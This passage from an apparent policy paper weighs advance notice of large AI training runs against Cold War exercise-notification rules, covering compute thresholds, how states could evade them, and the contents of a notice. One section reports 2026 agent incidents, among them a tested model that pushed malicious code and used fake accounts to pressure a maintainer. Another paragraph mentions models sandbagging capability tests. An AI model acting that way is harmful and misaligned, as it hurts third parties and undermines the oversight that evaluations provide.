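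If the exercise did frighten Soviet leaders, it was because a fairly small number of staff officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The 1975 agreement based notification on large bodies of troops in the field, which states could easily count, so it did not cover this rehearsal.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 dealt with the problem of names by defining activities according to what the troops did. Blackwill and Legro explain that Reforger now required notice because its soldiers travelled in organised units and gathered in one area after landing. The new definition still left out a much larger activity, the Soviet Union's twice-yearly rotation of about 125,000 conscripts in its forces in Eastern Europe, because the recruits arrived as individuals and dispersed. Western governments worried that Moscow could secretly add troops during a rotation by bringing in new men and keeping the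 old ones.

Threshold gaming means arranging, dividing or describing an activity so that it falls outside the notification rule. Relabelling is the easiest form because the activity does not have to change.

### Seven events in the life of a model

Developers usually build a model in stages. Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Post-training is everything done afterwards to improve the model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

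Running a finished model (inference) does not change it. Internal deployment means the developer's own staff and systems use a model that the public cannot. The table compares these events with public release and the opening of a large data centre.

| Event | Danger it tracks | Whether its start has a date | Who knows beforehand | Likely relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | A more capable model some months later | Yes, usually to the day | Developer and owner of the chips | An experiment, or the continuation of an old run |
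| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Sharp gains in reasoning, coding and independent action | Only loosely, since there are many rounds | Developer | Fine-tuning, maintenance or safety training |
| Distillation | Spread of a strong model's abilities to other developers | Yes for the training, hardly for collecting the outputs | Developer of the new model | Ordinary customer use, or synthetic data |
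| Large-scale running of a finished model | Huge numbers of AI agents at work on research or hacking | No, because use grows gradually | Developer and owner of the chips | Ordinary customer service |
| Internal deployment | Faster AI research, and accidents inside the developer's systems | Only loosely, since staff try early versions | Developer | Testing or evaluation |
| Public release | Misuse by outsiders | Yes, to the hour | Developer and selected partners | Preview or limited access |
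| Opening of a large data centre | Capacity for any of the above | Roughly, since sites open in phases | Builder, electricity supplier, local officials and satellite analysts | Ordinary cloud computing |

Pre-training is the easiest of these to write into a rule, because the developer knows when the run will start. It is less certain how well pre-training tracks danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a study of how rival states could check one another's AI work, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of pre-training as a proxy for risk, but warn that states may later have to focus on post-training or inference instead.

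In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *Nature* how it had applied reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained. The model's score on a set of American competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This training used 512 chips for a little over eight days, less than 4 per cent of the chip time DeepSeek had reported for training the original model. A notice sent before pre-training would not have revealed the improvement, and the threshold would have had to be very low to require a separate notice for so small a run. Other developers have since made this stage much larger. xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale". A rule that covered only pre-training would not require notice of such a run, however large.

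A rival government would probably most like to hear about internal deployment. A developer can use a new model to write code and run experiments for months before anyone outside knows that it exists. But staff start by trying out unfinished versions, and there is no clear date when trial use becomes ordinary use. A company that didn't want to report could describe everything before public release as testing.

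The opening of a data centre is the hardest event to hide, and a government often knows of it years ahead. But it shows only that a developer could train a large model, since the same building can also be used to serve customers. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than the buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites, covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and only a few companies make the chips.

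### Hard cases for the illustrative clause

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it in four more rounds of 2 × 10^25 each. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, but no single run exceeds 10^26, so the clause requires no notice. Many companies now train models this way, so the developer may not have intended to evade the clause.

NATO's exercises raised a similar question about what to count. From 1975 the alliance grouped its autumn exercises under the name Autumn Forge. Briefing slides published by the National Security Archive show 24 exercises in the 1982 series, running from 6 August to 7 November. The Helsinki rule applied to each manoeuvre and not to the series, though the series caught Moscow's attention. According to the State Department paper, the new format may have made the exercises look bigger than they were, and this was the main reason for the Soviet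 press campaign against them. For AI, the sensible unit is the model. The clause could count all the computation used to develop a model and require notice when the next stage would take the total over the threshold.

Adding up the training would still leave out inference, the computation used to run a finished model. A developer can get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by running many copies together. If a model uses 4 × 10^11 operations to produce each token (a short piece of text), then 10^26 FLOP, the size of training run that the clause would cover, could produce 250 trillion tokens. That is enough for more than 800,000 agents to write ten million tokens each, every day for a month. This might matter more to a rival than another training run, but the clause covers only training. Extending it to inference would bring in every large chatbot service.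 Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because the monitor would have to know about all of it.

The clause leaves unclear whether a state must announce training runs on its own territory, runs by its own companies, or both. If only territory counts, a company can avoid notice by renting a data centre in a country that has not joined. The Helsinki zone left a similar gap because it exempted most Soviet territory. According to SIPRI, the three exercises that the Soviet Union notified in 1983 took place around the Baltic republics and Belorussia, in East Germany, and in the Odessa military district, all outside the Soviet interior.

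That exemption made some military sense, because troops exercising beyond the Urals would have needed days or weeks to reach Western Europe. Distance gives no such warning with AI, because a trained model can be sent home over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer in under half an hour.

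The clause should therefore apply to both the developer's home state and the state where the chips are. The two governments might then announce the same run, but duplicate notices did no harm in 1983, when Britain and West Germany both announced the exercise Eternal Triangle. The clause would still not cover a run if neither state participates.

The wording "any AI training run" includes a secret military one. The 1975 rule applied to armies, so a state could hardly argue that military activity is unsuitable for notice in principle. But its notice could still be true and uninformative. A contractor could train a general-purpose model, the government could announce it as one, and the armed forces could later adapt it with far less computation than the original training.

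A government could also give no notice of a run. Scher and Thiergart point out that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places might jointly carry out a large run. They expect such concealment mainly where an agreement prohibits large runs, and otherwise expect developers to use a few big data centres. A rule that requires only notice gives states less reason to hide runs than a ban would, but a government that expected its rival to react badly would still have reason to.

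A developer that openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses track of the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can continue the training. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with models from Meta and Alibaba, training them further on about 800,000 examples that it had produced largely with its own stronger model. The US government could not have announced that work because neither it nor Meta had any part in it, and the work used far too little computation to require a notice from the Chinese government.

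The European Commission has faced the same difficulty. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a developer itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Publication of the weights is the last event in this chain with a publicly known date, so a rule meant to cover the spread of capabilities would have to include it as a trigger for notice.

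### The agent incidents of 2026

Many of the AI events that alarmed governments in 2026 happened while developers or officials were testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

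Of these incidents, the illustrative clause comes closest to covering the Australian Medicare breach, because OpenAI said it happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If that exercise was part of a run above 10^26 FLOP, and Australia and the United States had both adopted the clause, the United States would have told Australia about the run three weeks before it began. The notice would have named OpenAI, described the model as general-purpose, and given a size and two dates. Australian officials would not have learned whether the agent could reach the internet, and would have had no reason to check the Medicare service. The prime minister later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, *Information Age*, November 2026).

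In July, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic had already announced the model in June, so notices of its training and release would have gone out before the test and would not have covered it. The danger came from the test conditions, which, according to Anthropic, combined internet access with disabled cyber safeguards.

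One could instead require notice whenever someone gives a powerful agent access to live outside systems with its safeguards off. This trigger would track the danger much better than a training run does. But developers and testers may do this many times a week, often with little lead time, and foreign ministries could not usefully exchange 21-day notices about it. Domestic rules on testing seem better suited to preventing such incidents, and a channel like the one China and the United States agreed on in September could carry a warning after one occurs.

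Relabelling would also be easy. According to *The Next Web*'s *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act already covers such tests.

This evidence alone is not enough to reject the clause. The clause is meant to keep governments from misjudging one another's plans, and none of these incidents is known to have led one state to suspect another of an attack. But the incidents do show that a state could announce every large training run, fully and on time, and still surprise its neighbours.

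### Notice of training and notice of deployment

Notice of training is practical because the largest runs are few enough for diplomats to handle, they start on a known day, and the other government hears of them while there is still time to ask questions. But neither government knows at that stage what the model will be able to do.

Deployment could trigger a notice, since by then the developer has test results and the model is about to have some effect. Public release is a poor trigger because companies advertise their releases anyway, so a notice would give a rival a few weeks' warning at most. A rival would most want to know about use by armed forces or intelligence services, but governments are least likely to announce that. The remaining option is internal deployment, which would be informative, but it is hard to tell when it begins.

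If states could agree on only one event, training would be the better choice, because a promise to report it is specific enough that a state could be shown to have broken it. The clause would need to define training more broadly than it does now, to cover any computation that takes one model's total over the threshold, including reinforcement learning and later improvements, wherever the chips are.

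A second duty could apply when a developer first puts such a model to regular use. The Stockholm approach of defining an activity by what happens would help here. Use might count as regular if people outside the model's development and testing teams rely on it for their normal work, or if the model runs for long periods without supervision. Developers would still argue about borderline cases, but they could no longer avoid the duty by calling everything a test.

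States may well refuse this second duty or make it optional, as they did with notice of military movements in 1975. A government could then announce a training run, which its rival might already have guessed from satellite pictures of the data centre, and say nothing when its army began to use the model.

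## Size thresholds and how states stay under them

Breaches of a promise to announce "major" training runs would be almost impossible to prove, because a government could always claim that an unannounced run was not major. The 1975 signatories avoided this problem by setting a threshold of 25,000 troops, and the illustrative clause sets one of 10^26 FLOP. With a numerical threshold, one government can show that another has broken its promise, but every government also knows how large an exercise or training run it can conduct without announcing it.

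### Why count computation

A rival government mainly wants to know what a new model will be able to do. Nobody knows this before training, so training compute is used as a proxy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for using it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate against the hardware without seeing the model's design. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold affects only a few rich developers.

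That last relationship is statistical. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts a model's overall score across many tests fairly well, but it is a poor guide to any single task. A government worried specifically about hacking would learn little from a FLOP count. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but the most appropriate one at present, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

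The researcher Sara Hooker goes further, arguing in a 2024 paper quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the relationship between compute and risk is changing so quickly that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted". Erben and colleagues reply that the EU does not depend on the threshold alone, since the Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below it. States that had only exchanged promises would have no such body. But a badly chosen threshold would do them less harm, because it would lead only to an unnecessary or missing notification, whereas in a licensing law it can burden harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

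### Two estimates of the same run

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A much more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more.

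In this form the formula applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A dense model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A mixture of the same size that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about 170 trillion.

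The other estimate comes from the hardware. It splits the speed that each chip sustains into a peak speed and a rate of utilisation:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time.

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days if each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and ran at 40 per cent utilisation.

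With 500,000 such chips, the same run takes just under 6 days. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. A run using all of that capacity at the same utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two days.

These speeds make it hard to give 21 days' notice. On 500,000 chips, the notice period would be more than three times as long as the run. A run planned to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold if it continued for another seven hours, and the developer might well decide on the last day to extend it. Even without such changes, Erben and colleagues think developers typically become sure that a model will exceed a threshold only one to three weeks before the main run. Even an honest government might therefore have to rely on an exception like the one for manoeuvres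 arranged at short notice.

### How far a declared total can move

Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues. Over 29 days, the 100,000 chips in the example would perform between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The developer can measure its utilisation in short trial runs, but a foreign government that knows only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the run should have been announced.

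The number format can shift the total by another factor of two. Halving the binary digits used to store each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. If the developer in the example switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, its cluster would perform 2 × 10^26 operations in 29 days. An official who used the 16-bit speed would calculate half that. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count every operation equally, whatever the format. This is reasonable, since models trained with the same number of operations in different formats seem to differ little. The clause should also count operations on whole numbers, as California's law does, because FLOP refers only to floating-point operations.

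The two formulas do not always agree either. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, while earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and take the geometric mean. The European Commission lets developers choose a method and accepts an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could report 8 × 10^25 in good faith for a run that ended slightly above 10^26. These discrepancies hardly matter for sorting models by order of magnitude, but they matter more for judging whether a state has kept a promise.

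The widest differences come from deciding what to count. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 3 × 10^25 FLOP and starts again. It pre-trains the final model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and applies reinforcement learning with 2 × 10^25. It also uses 2 × 10^25 to generate private training data with an older model, which took 2 × 10^26 to train.

| What the developer counts | Declared total (FLOP) | Notice due at 10^26? |
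|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| All training of the final model, roughly as Erben and colleagues propose | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the generated data, roughly as the European Commission requires | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus the abandoned run | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same, plus the training of the older model | 3.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

Leaving out the abandoned run makes sense if the aim is to judge the final model, which used nothing from it except what the engineers learned. Advance notice, however, depends on a run's planned size. If the developer had expected the abandoned run to exceed the threshold, its government would already have announced it.

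*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use. Erben and colleagues think any major developer keeps careful accounts because compute is so expensive, which is more plausible for runs as large as 10^26 FLOP. The argument from precedent assumes that all states will agree on whether a run falls under the rule. With a shared counting method, they could agree, but only on runs well above or below the threshold.

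### Zapad-2017

The Vienna Document succeeded the Stockholm Document. Its 2011 version requires states to give notice of military exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to admit foreign observers if the number reaches 13,000. For Zapad, a joint exercise with Russia in September 2017, Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for observers.

RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017), a commentary by Igor Sutyagin for a British defence think tank, put the real total at about 65,000 to 70,000 troops. Sutyagin looked at the forces that Russian and Belarusian officials had said or implied would take part, including up to 20,000 airborne troops, 11,700 from the Baltic Fleet's ground forces and 9,800 from an army corps in the far north. Together with the declared 12,700, these come to about 54,000, so the estimate must include forces that the commentary does not list. The commentary also dates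 from the start of the exercise, before anyone could compare the estimate with what happened.

Litzenberger (2017), in *Beyond Zapad 2017*, is more cautious. Litzenberger, who had just served as deputy head of the American mission to NATO, strongly criticised Russia's conduct but thought the exercise probably involved fewer than the 100,000 troops that many analysts had predicted. The true number may never be known, so the case for under-declaration rests more on Russia's pattern of declarations than on any one estimate. NATO officials told Litzenberger that Russia had declared every exercise since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops, although Russian state media later reported about 100,000 in the exercises of 2014 and 2015.

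Russia could often defend its figures by choosing what to count. It held other exercises nearby at the same time and said they belonged to separate commands. In 2017, troops also trained in Russia, to the north and south of the declared exercise in Belarus. The official dates were 14 to 20 September, but signs along the border warned residents to keep away between early August and the end of September. In 2009, according to RUSI, Russia declared one large exercise as three. After the Kavkaz exercise of 2016, the news agency TASS reported more than 120,000 participants, including civilians, but added that no more than 12,500 had taken part in the southern area at any one time.

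A developer could use similar methods to keep a training run under a threshold. The easiest is to stop just short of it. A run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP uses 1 per cent less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP and would produce practically the same model.

A state could also divide one project into several. Suppose it trains ten specialised models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest component, giving 10^25 FLOP, although they acknowledge that developers might use this rule to hide compute. The European Commission would count the training behind all the combined parts, giving 10^26 FLOP.

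Counting only the final stage can hide the total even when each statement is accurate, as with the TASS report on Kavkaz. A run can also stay under the threshold by spreading across sites if the rule counts the computation at each data centre separately. Four sites that each contribute 3 × 10^25 FLOP would together train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Spreading a run across sites is becoming easier because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes, reinforcement learning requires less communication between computers than earlier training methods.

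A developer may also stay under the threshold without splitting a training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts at each question. None of the existing regimes the paper surveys imposes duties based on the computation used for those attempts.

The Zapad figure was below the threshold for observers but above the one for notification. Russia and Belarus evidently minded giving notice less than having the exercise inspected. This suggests that governments will try harder to stay below a threshold when crossing it has greater consequences. Under the illustrative clause, crossing 10^26 FLOP would only require a government to send a few lines of text, so governments would have little reason to cheat. Companies might have more reason, because domestic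 legal duties begin at the same figure. If a company stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid those duties, the run would not trigger a foreign notice either.

### Why a fixed number drifts

The military threshold meant roughly the same thing in 1985 as in 1975, but what an AI threshold captures can change within a year as methods improve and budgets grow.

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates the reduction at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. On the central estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 next year and 10^24 the year after. Ho warns that the evidence is poor, because developers often do not disclose their compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy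 to be useful for comparing models over long periods.

Other estimates vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, based on the models that reached each level with the least compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 a year with the data and model size held fixed. Much of the gap exists because the MIRI figure includes better data and post-training, while Gundlach tries to isolate the effect of better algorithms. The broader measure is more relevant to a threshold, because a developer that wants to stay under it can use every kind of improvement.

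Algorithmic progress may erode size thresholds more slowly than headline estimates imply. Researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, and found that much of the rest depends on the size of the run. If they are right, the largest efficiency gains go to runs that are already large, and small runs catch up more slowly.

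Developers do not always need a bigger training run to make a better model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Growing budgets, by contrast, push more models over the threshold. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, but it makes large training runs easier to afford.

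Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs only to about the middle of 2025, identifies 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that might be. Epoch estimates more than 10^26 FLOP for only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). These counts are minimums, because several developers released too little information for any estimate.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 to about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If Epoch AI's middle forecast is right, governments would send about one notice a week at the 10^26 threshold between 2027 and 2030,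 and more if further training of an existing model also counted. Foreign ministries could handle that number, but each notice would attract less attention.

A threshold that only one side reaches is a poor basis for exchanging notices, and the same list illustrates the problem. The largest Chinese model with an estimate on the list, GLM-4-Plus, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Based on the public estimates, every notice under the illustrative clause up to mid-2025 would have come from the United States. With a threshold of 10^25, China would have had to announce at least four models. Chinese developers have probably built larger models since then.

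Drafters therefore have to decide what the threshold should identify. If it is meant to identify the few largest runs in the world, it must rise about fivefold a year, from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 and then 2.5 × 10^27. If it is meant to identify models above a certain level of capability, Ho's estimate implies that it must fall tenfold a year, to 10^25 and then 10^24. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 2,500. To keep rivals from misjudging each other's most advanced work, the threshold should rise with the largest runs, but slowly enough that the state with fewer chips still has runs above it.

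### Repairs and their costs

Counting compute by model instead of by run requires records of the earlier models each one was built from, sometimes over years and across companies. A developer could still keep an older model's compute out of the total by distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the older one's outputs (the teacher's) without inheriting its weights. In an early case that Ho describes, distillation preserved 97 per cent of a model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the original compute. The clause could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, but then even a tiny student of a large model would require a notice. The European Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out, which is probably the better choice.

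Counting every stage has another drawback. Once a model had passed 10^26 FLOP, governments would have to give notice of every later improvement, including routine maintenance. They could instead require a new notice only after a substantial addition of compute. The draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It sets a separate limit for post-training at a tenth of its limit for training runs. The same proportion here would put the threshold for a new notice at 10^25 FLOP. Developers would then have a reason to move work into activities that do not look like training, such as buying generated data from another company.

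Small omissions can also matter. To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these make up less than 20 per cent of total compute. A developer that declared 9 × 10^25 on that basis might have used 1.1 × 10^26.

States could also announce large clusters of chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, which is equal to the combined peak of the 100,000 chips in the worked example. Such notices would be fairly rare, and they could come early because the largest data centres take about two years to build.

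Notices about clusters would reveal little about training, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A cluster rule also encourages developers to build several smaller sites and connect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. A ban may need a limit that low, but it would be absurd for voluntary notification, so a voluntary cluster rule would have to tolerate some evasion.

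Capability triggers, such as requiring a state to give notice when a model passes an agreed hacking test, would most closely match what governments fear. But developers can test a model only after they have trained at least part of it, so the notice could not come before the run. Results also depend on how the testers phrase the questions and how much help they give the model. A developer could train a model to underperform (sandbagging) or test a weaker version than the one it uses. States would also have to agree on the tests, which might mean telling a rival which capabilities worry them most. A capability trigger would work better for requiring a second notice after training than for replacing the first.

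Cost is another possible trigger, and officials may find dollars easier to understand than FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so 10^26 would cost about $70 million. But computing gets cheaper every year, and companies could argue over whether to count salaries and failed experiments. A company that owns its chips could also set a low internal price for using them.

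States will have to revise whichever trigger they choose. Erben and colleagues suggest a review twice a year, or a threshold automatically set at a tenth of the largest known run. A developer could raise the automatic threshold for everybody by exaggerating its largest run, or keep it down by concealing that run. Frequent reviews make it hard for developers to plan, since a run may last for months and the rule could change before it ends.

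Frequent reviews would also be difficult for states bound only by a political promise. The proposed treaties would give an international body power to adjust their thresholds, but the Helsinki states had no such body and took eleven years to replace theirs. At the present rate, frontier training compute would grow 125-fold in three years, the time between the opening of the Belgrade and Madrid meetings. It would be safer to write a timetable into the clause from the start, raising the threshold modestly every year unless the states agree otherwise. The threshold could begin at 10^25 FLOP per model, so that both China and the United States have something to announce, though this would produce more notices than necessary in the first few years.

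## What advance notice tells a rival

A threshold determines which training runs a government has to announce, but announcing them is worthwhile only if it makes other governments less likely to misjudge that government.

In 1975 governments feared a surprise attack. Suppose West German officers saw 30,000 Warsaw Pact troops gathering near the border in early September. If they had received notice three weeks earlier of a manoeuvre of that size in that area, ending on 12 September, they could check the troops against it. The troops were probably exercising if they matched the notice and went home on the 12th, but there was reason for alarm if they had come unannounced or stayed on.

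Rivals also drew conclusions from breaches of the rules. Hughes (2021), in *Undermining a measure of confidence*, studied how NATO responded to Soviet and Russian exercises between 1980 and 2017. The size and make-up of an exercise rarely changed NATO's view of Moscow's intentions. Perceived breaches of the notification rules did, because NATO took them as a sign that Moscow was not committed to rules at all. Hughes calls the regime a "tripwire". An AI notification rule might work the same way, provided other governments could discover an unannounced training run.

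### Three fears about a rival's AI

Unlike a military exercise, after which the troops go home, a training run produces a new model, so the effect of advance notice depends on what the other government fears.

One fear is that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Truthful notice would ease this fear only in governments that had overestimated their rivals, and could worsen it in those that had underestimated them. For example, American officials who expected a Chinese run of 10^27 FLOP would relax somewhat on hearing that it would be 2 × 10^26, but the same notice would alarm them if they had expected 5 × 10^25.

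Advance notice does almost nothing to ease a rival's fear of a concealed military project, because a state can keep quiet about the run or announce the model as a general-purpose one. The main benefit here is that a rule against unannounced runs would make it harder for a state to explain one away if it were discovered.

A government may also fear that its rival will build an unsafe system that escapes control and harms other countries too. The illustrative clause requires no information about safety, so it would not reduce this fear. The clause could even increase it, because the government would learn the starting date of a run it considered reckless and have no means of stopping it.

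### When silence is informative

If states reliably announce their large runs, the absence of a notice is also informative. Let *p* be the chance that a rival conducts a large run in a given period, and *q* the share of such runs that it announces. Then

chance of a run, given no notice = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*).

Suppose the chance of a run in a given period, *p*, is 30 per cent, and the share of its runs that the rival announces, *q*, is 80 per cent. Out of 100 periods, 30 contain a run, and the rival announces 24 of them. The other 6, together with the 70 periods that have no run, make 76 silent periods. The chance that a silent period contains a run is therefore about 8 per cent, down from 30. If the rival announces only 30 per cent of its runs, 21 of the 91 silent periods contain a run, and the chance falls only to about 23 per cent.

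The calculation assumes that the rival never announces a run it does not conduct. If the reliable rival also sent false notices in 7 of the 70 empty periods, the chance of a run after silence would barely change, at about 9 per cent. But a notice would no longer be proof of a run, because only 24 of the 31 notices, or 77 per cent, would be true.

The other assumptions are more troublesome. The recipient has to know *p* and *q*, and at first it would know neither. The calculation also assumes that there is at most one run in each period and that the period is long enough for any notice to have arrived. The starting chance of 30 per cent may also be much too low for the United States or China, whose companies train large models almost continuously. With a starting chance of 90 per cent and the same 80 per cent reliability, silence still leaves a 64 per cent chance of a run. Silence is most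 informative about countries that seldom train at this scale, which are not the countries that worry their rivals most.

The formula also treats the unannounced runs as a random selection. Suppose the rival never announces 5 of the 30 runs because they are secret military ones, but announces 24 of the 25 commercial runs. It still announces 80 per cent of its runs, and silence still lowers the chance of a large run to about 8 per cent. But the chance of a secret military run rises from 5 per cent to 6.6 per cent (5 in 76), because silence rules out most commercial runs but no military ones.

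### What to put in a notice

Drafters could add the site and the developer's planned safety tests to what the clause already requires. Each item that helps a worried government may also help a spy, a saboteur or a competitor.

| Item | Reassurance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Distinguishes a known company from a military laboratory | Points hackers and sanctions officials to a particular company |
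| General purpose | Very little, since "general-purpose model" fits nearly every large run | Almost none |
| Approximate size | Corrects a wrong estimate of the rival's effort | Gives competitors an idea of the budget and the number of chips |
| Site | Lets the recipient check the notice against satellite pictures | Helps anyone planning sabotage or a break-in |
| Start and end dates | Makes a late, early or extended run noticeable | Tells thieves when a finished model will be on the machines |
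| Planned safety tests | Offers some evidence that the developer takes accidents seriously | May reveal weak spots, or help the rival improve its own systems |

The site is the hardest item to judge. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that states have overcome similar or worse worries before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. However, those states were getting verified agreements in return, while a state that gave a Helsinki-style notice would get only another notice.

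Some proposals for AI also rest on threats to attack data centres. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites two, one by Hendrycks and colleagues and one by the AI Futures Project, in which the threat of sabotage would sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A government that took such threats seriously would not want to disclose which building held the next frontier model. Naming only a region, much as the 1975 notices named an area, would be a reasonable compromise.

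Theft is a more ordinary worry than sabotage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. The weights are most valuable near the end of a run. A notice should therefore give only the month in which the run will end, although the 21-day rule requires an exact start date.

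In a report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre discuss a trade-off in sharing safety tests for military AI. Explaining how to test a system well could make an adversary's weapons more reliable and so more effective, and a government would have to decide whether it would rather face a reliable enemy system or an accident-prone one. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing an outline of the testing process without the technical details. A notice might list the dangers the developer will test for, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and leave out the test questions and results. The list would take little effort to send, but a government could promise tests and never run them.

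### The quarrel over distillation

How much each side would read into a notice depends on how it views the other's motives, and the recent dispute over distillation illustrates those views. In February 2026, according to Just Security, three leading American developers disclosed industrial-scale efforts to extract their models' abilities. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

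On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026).

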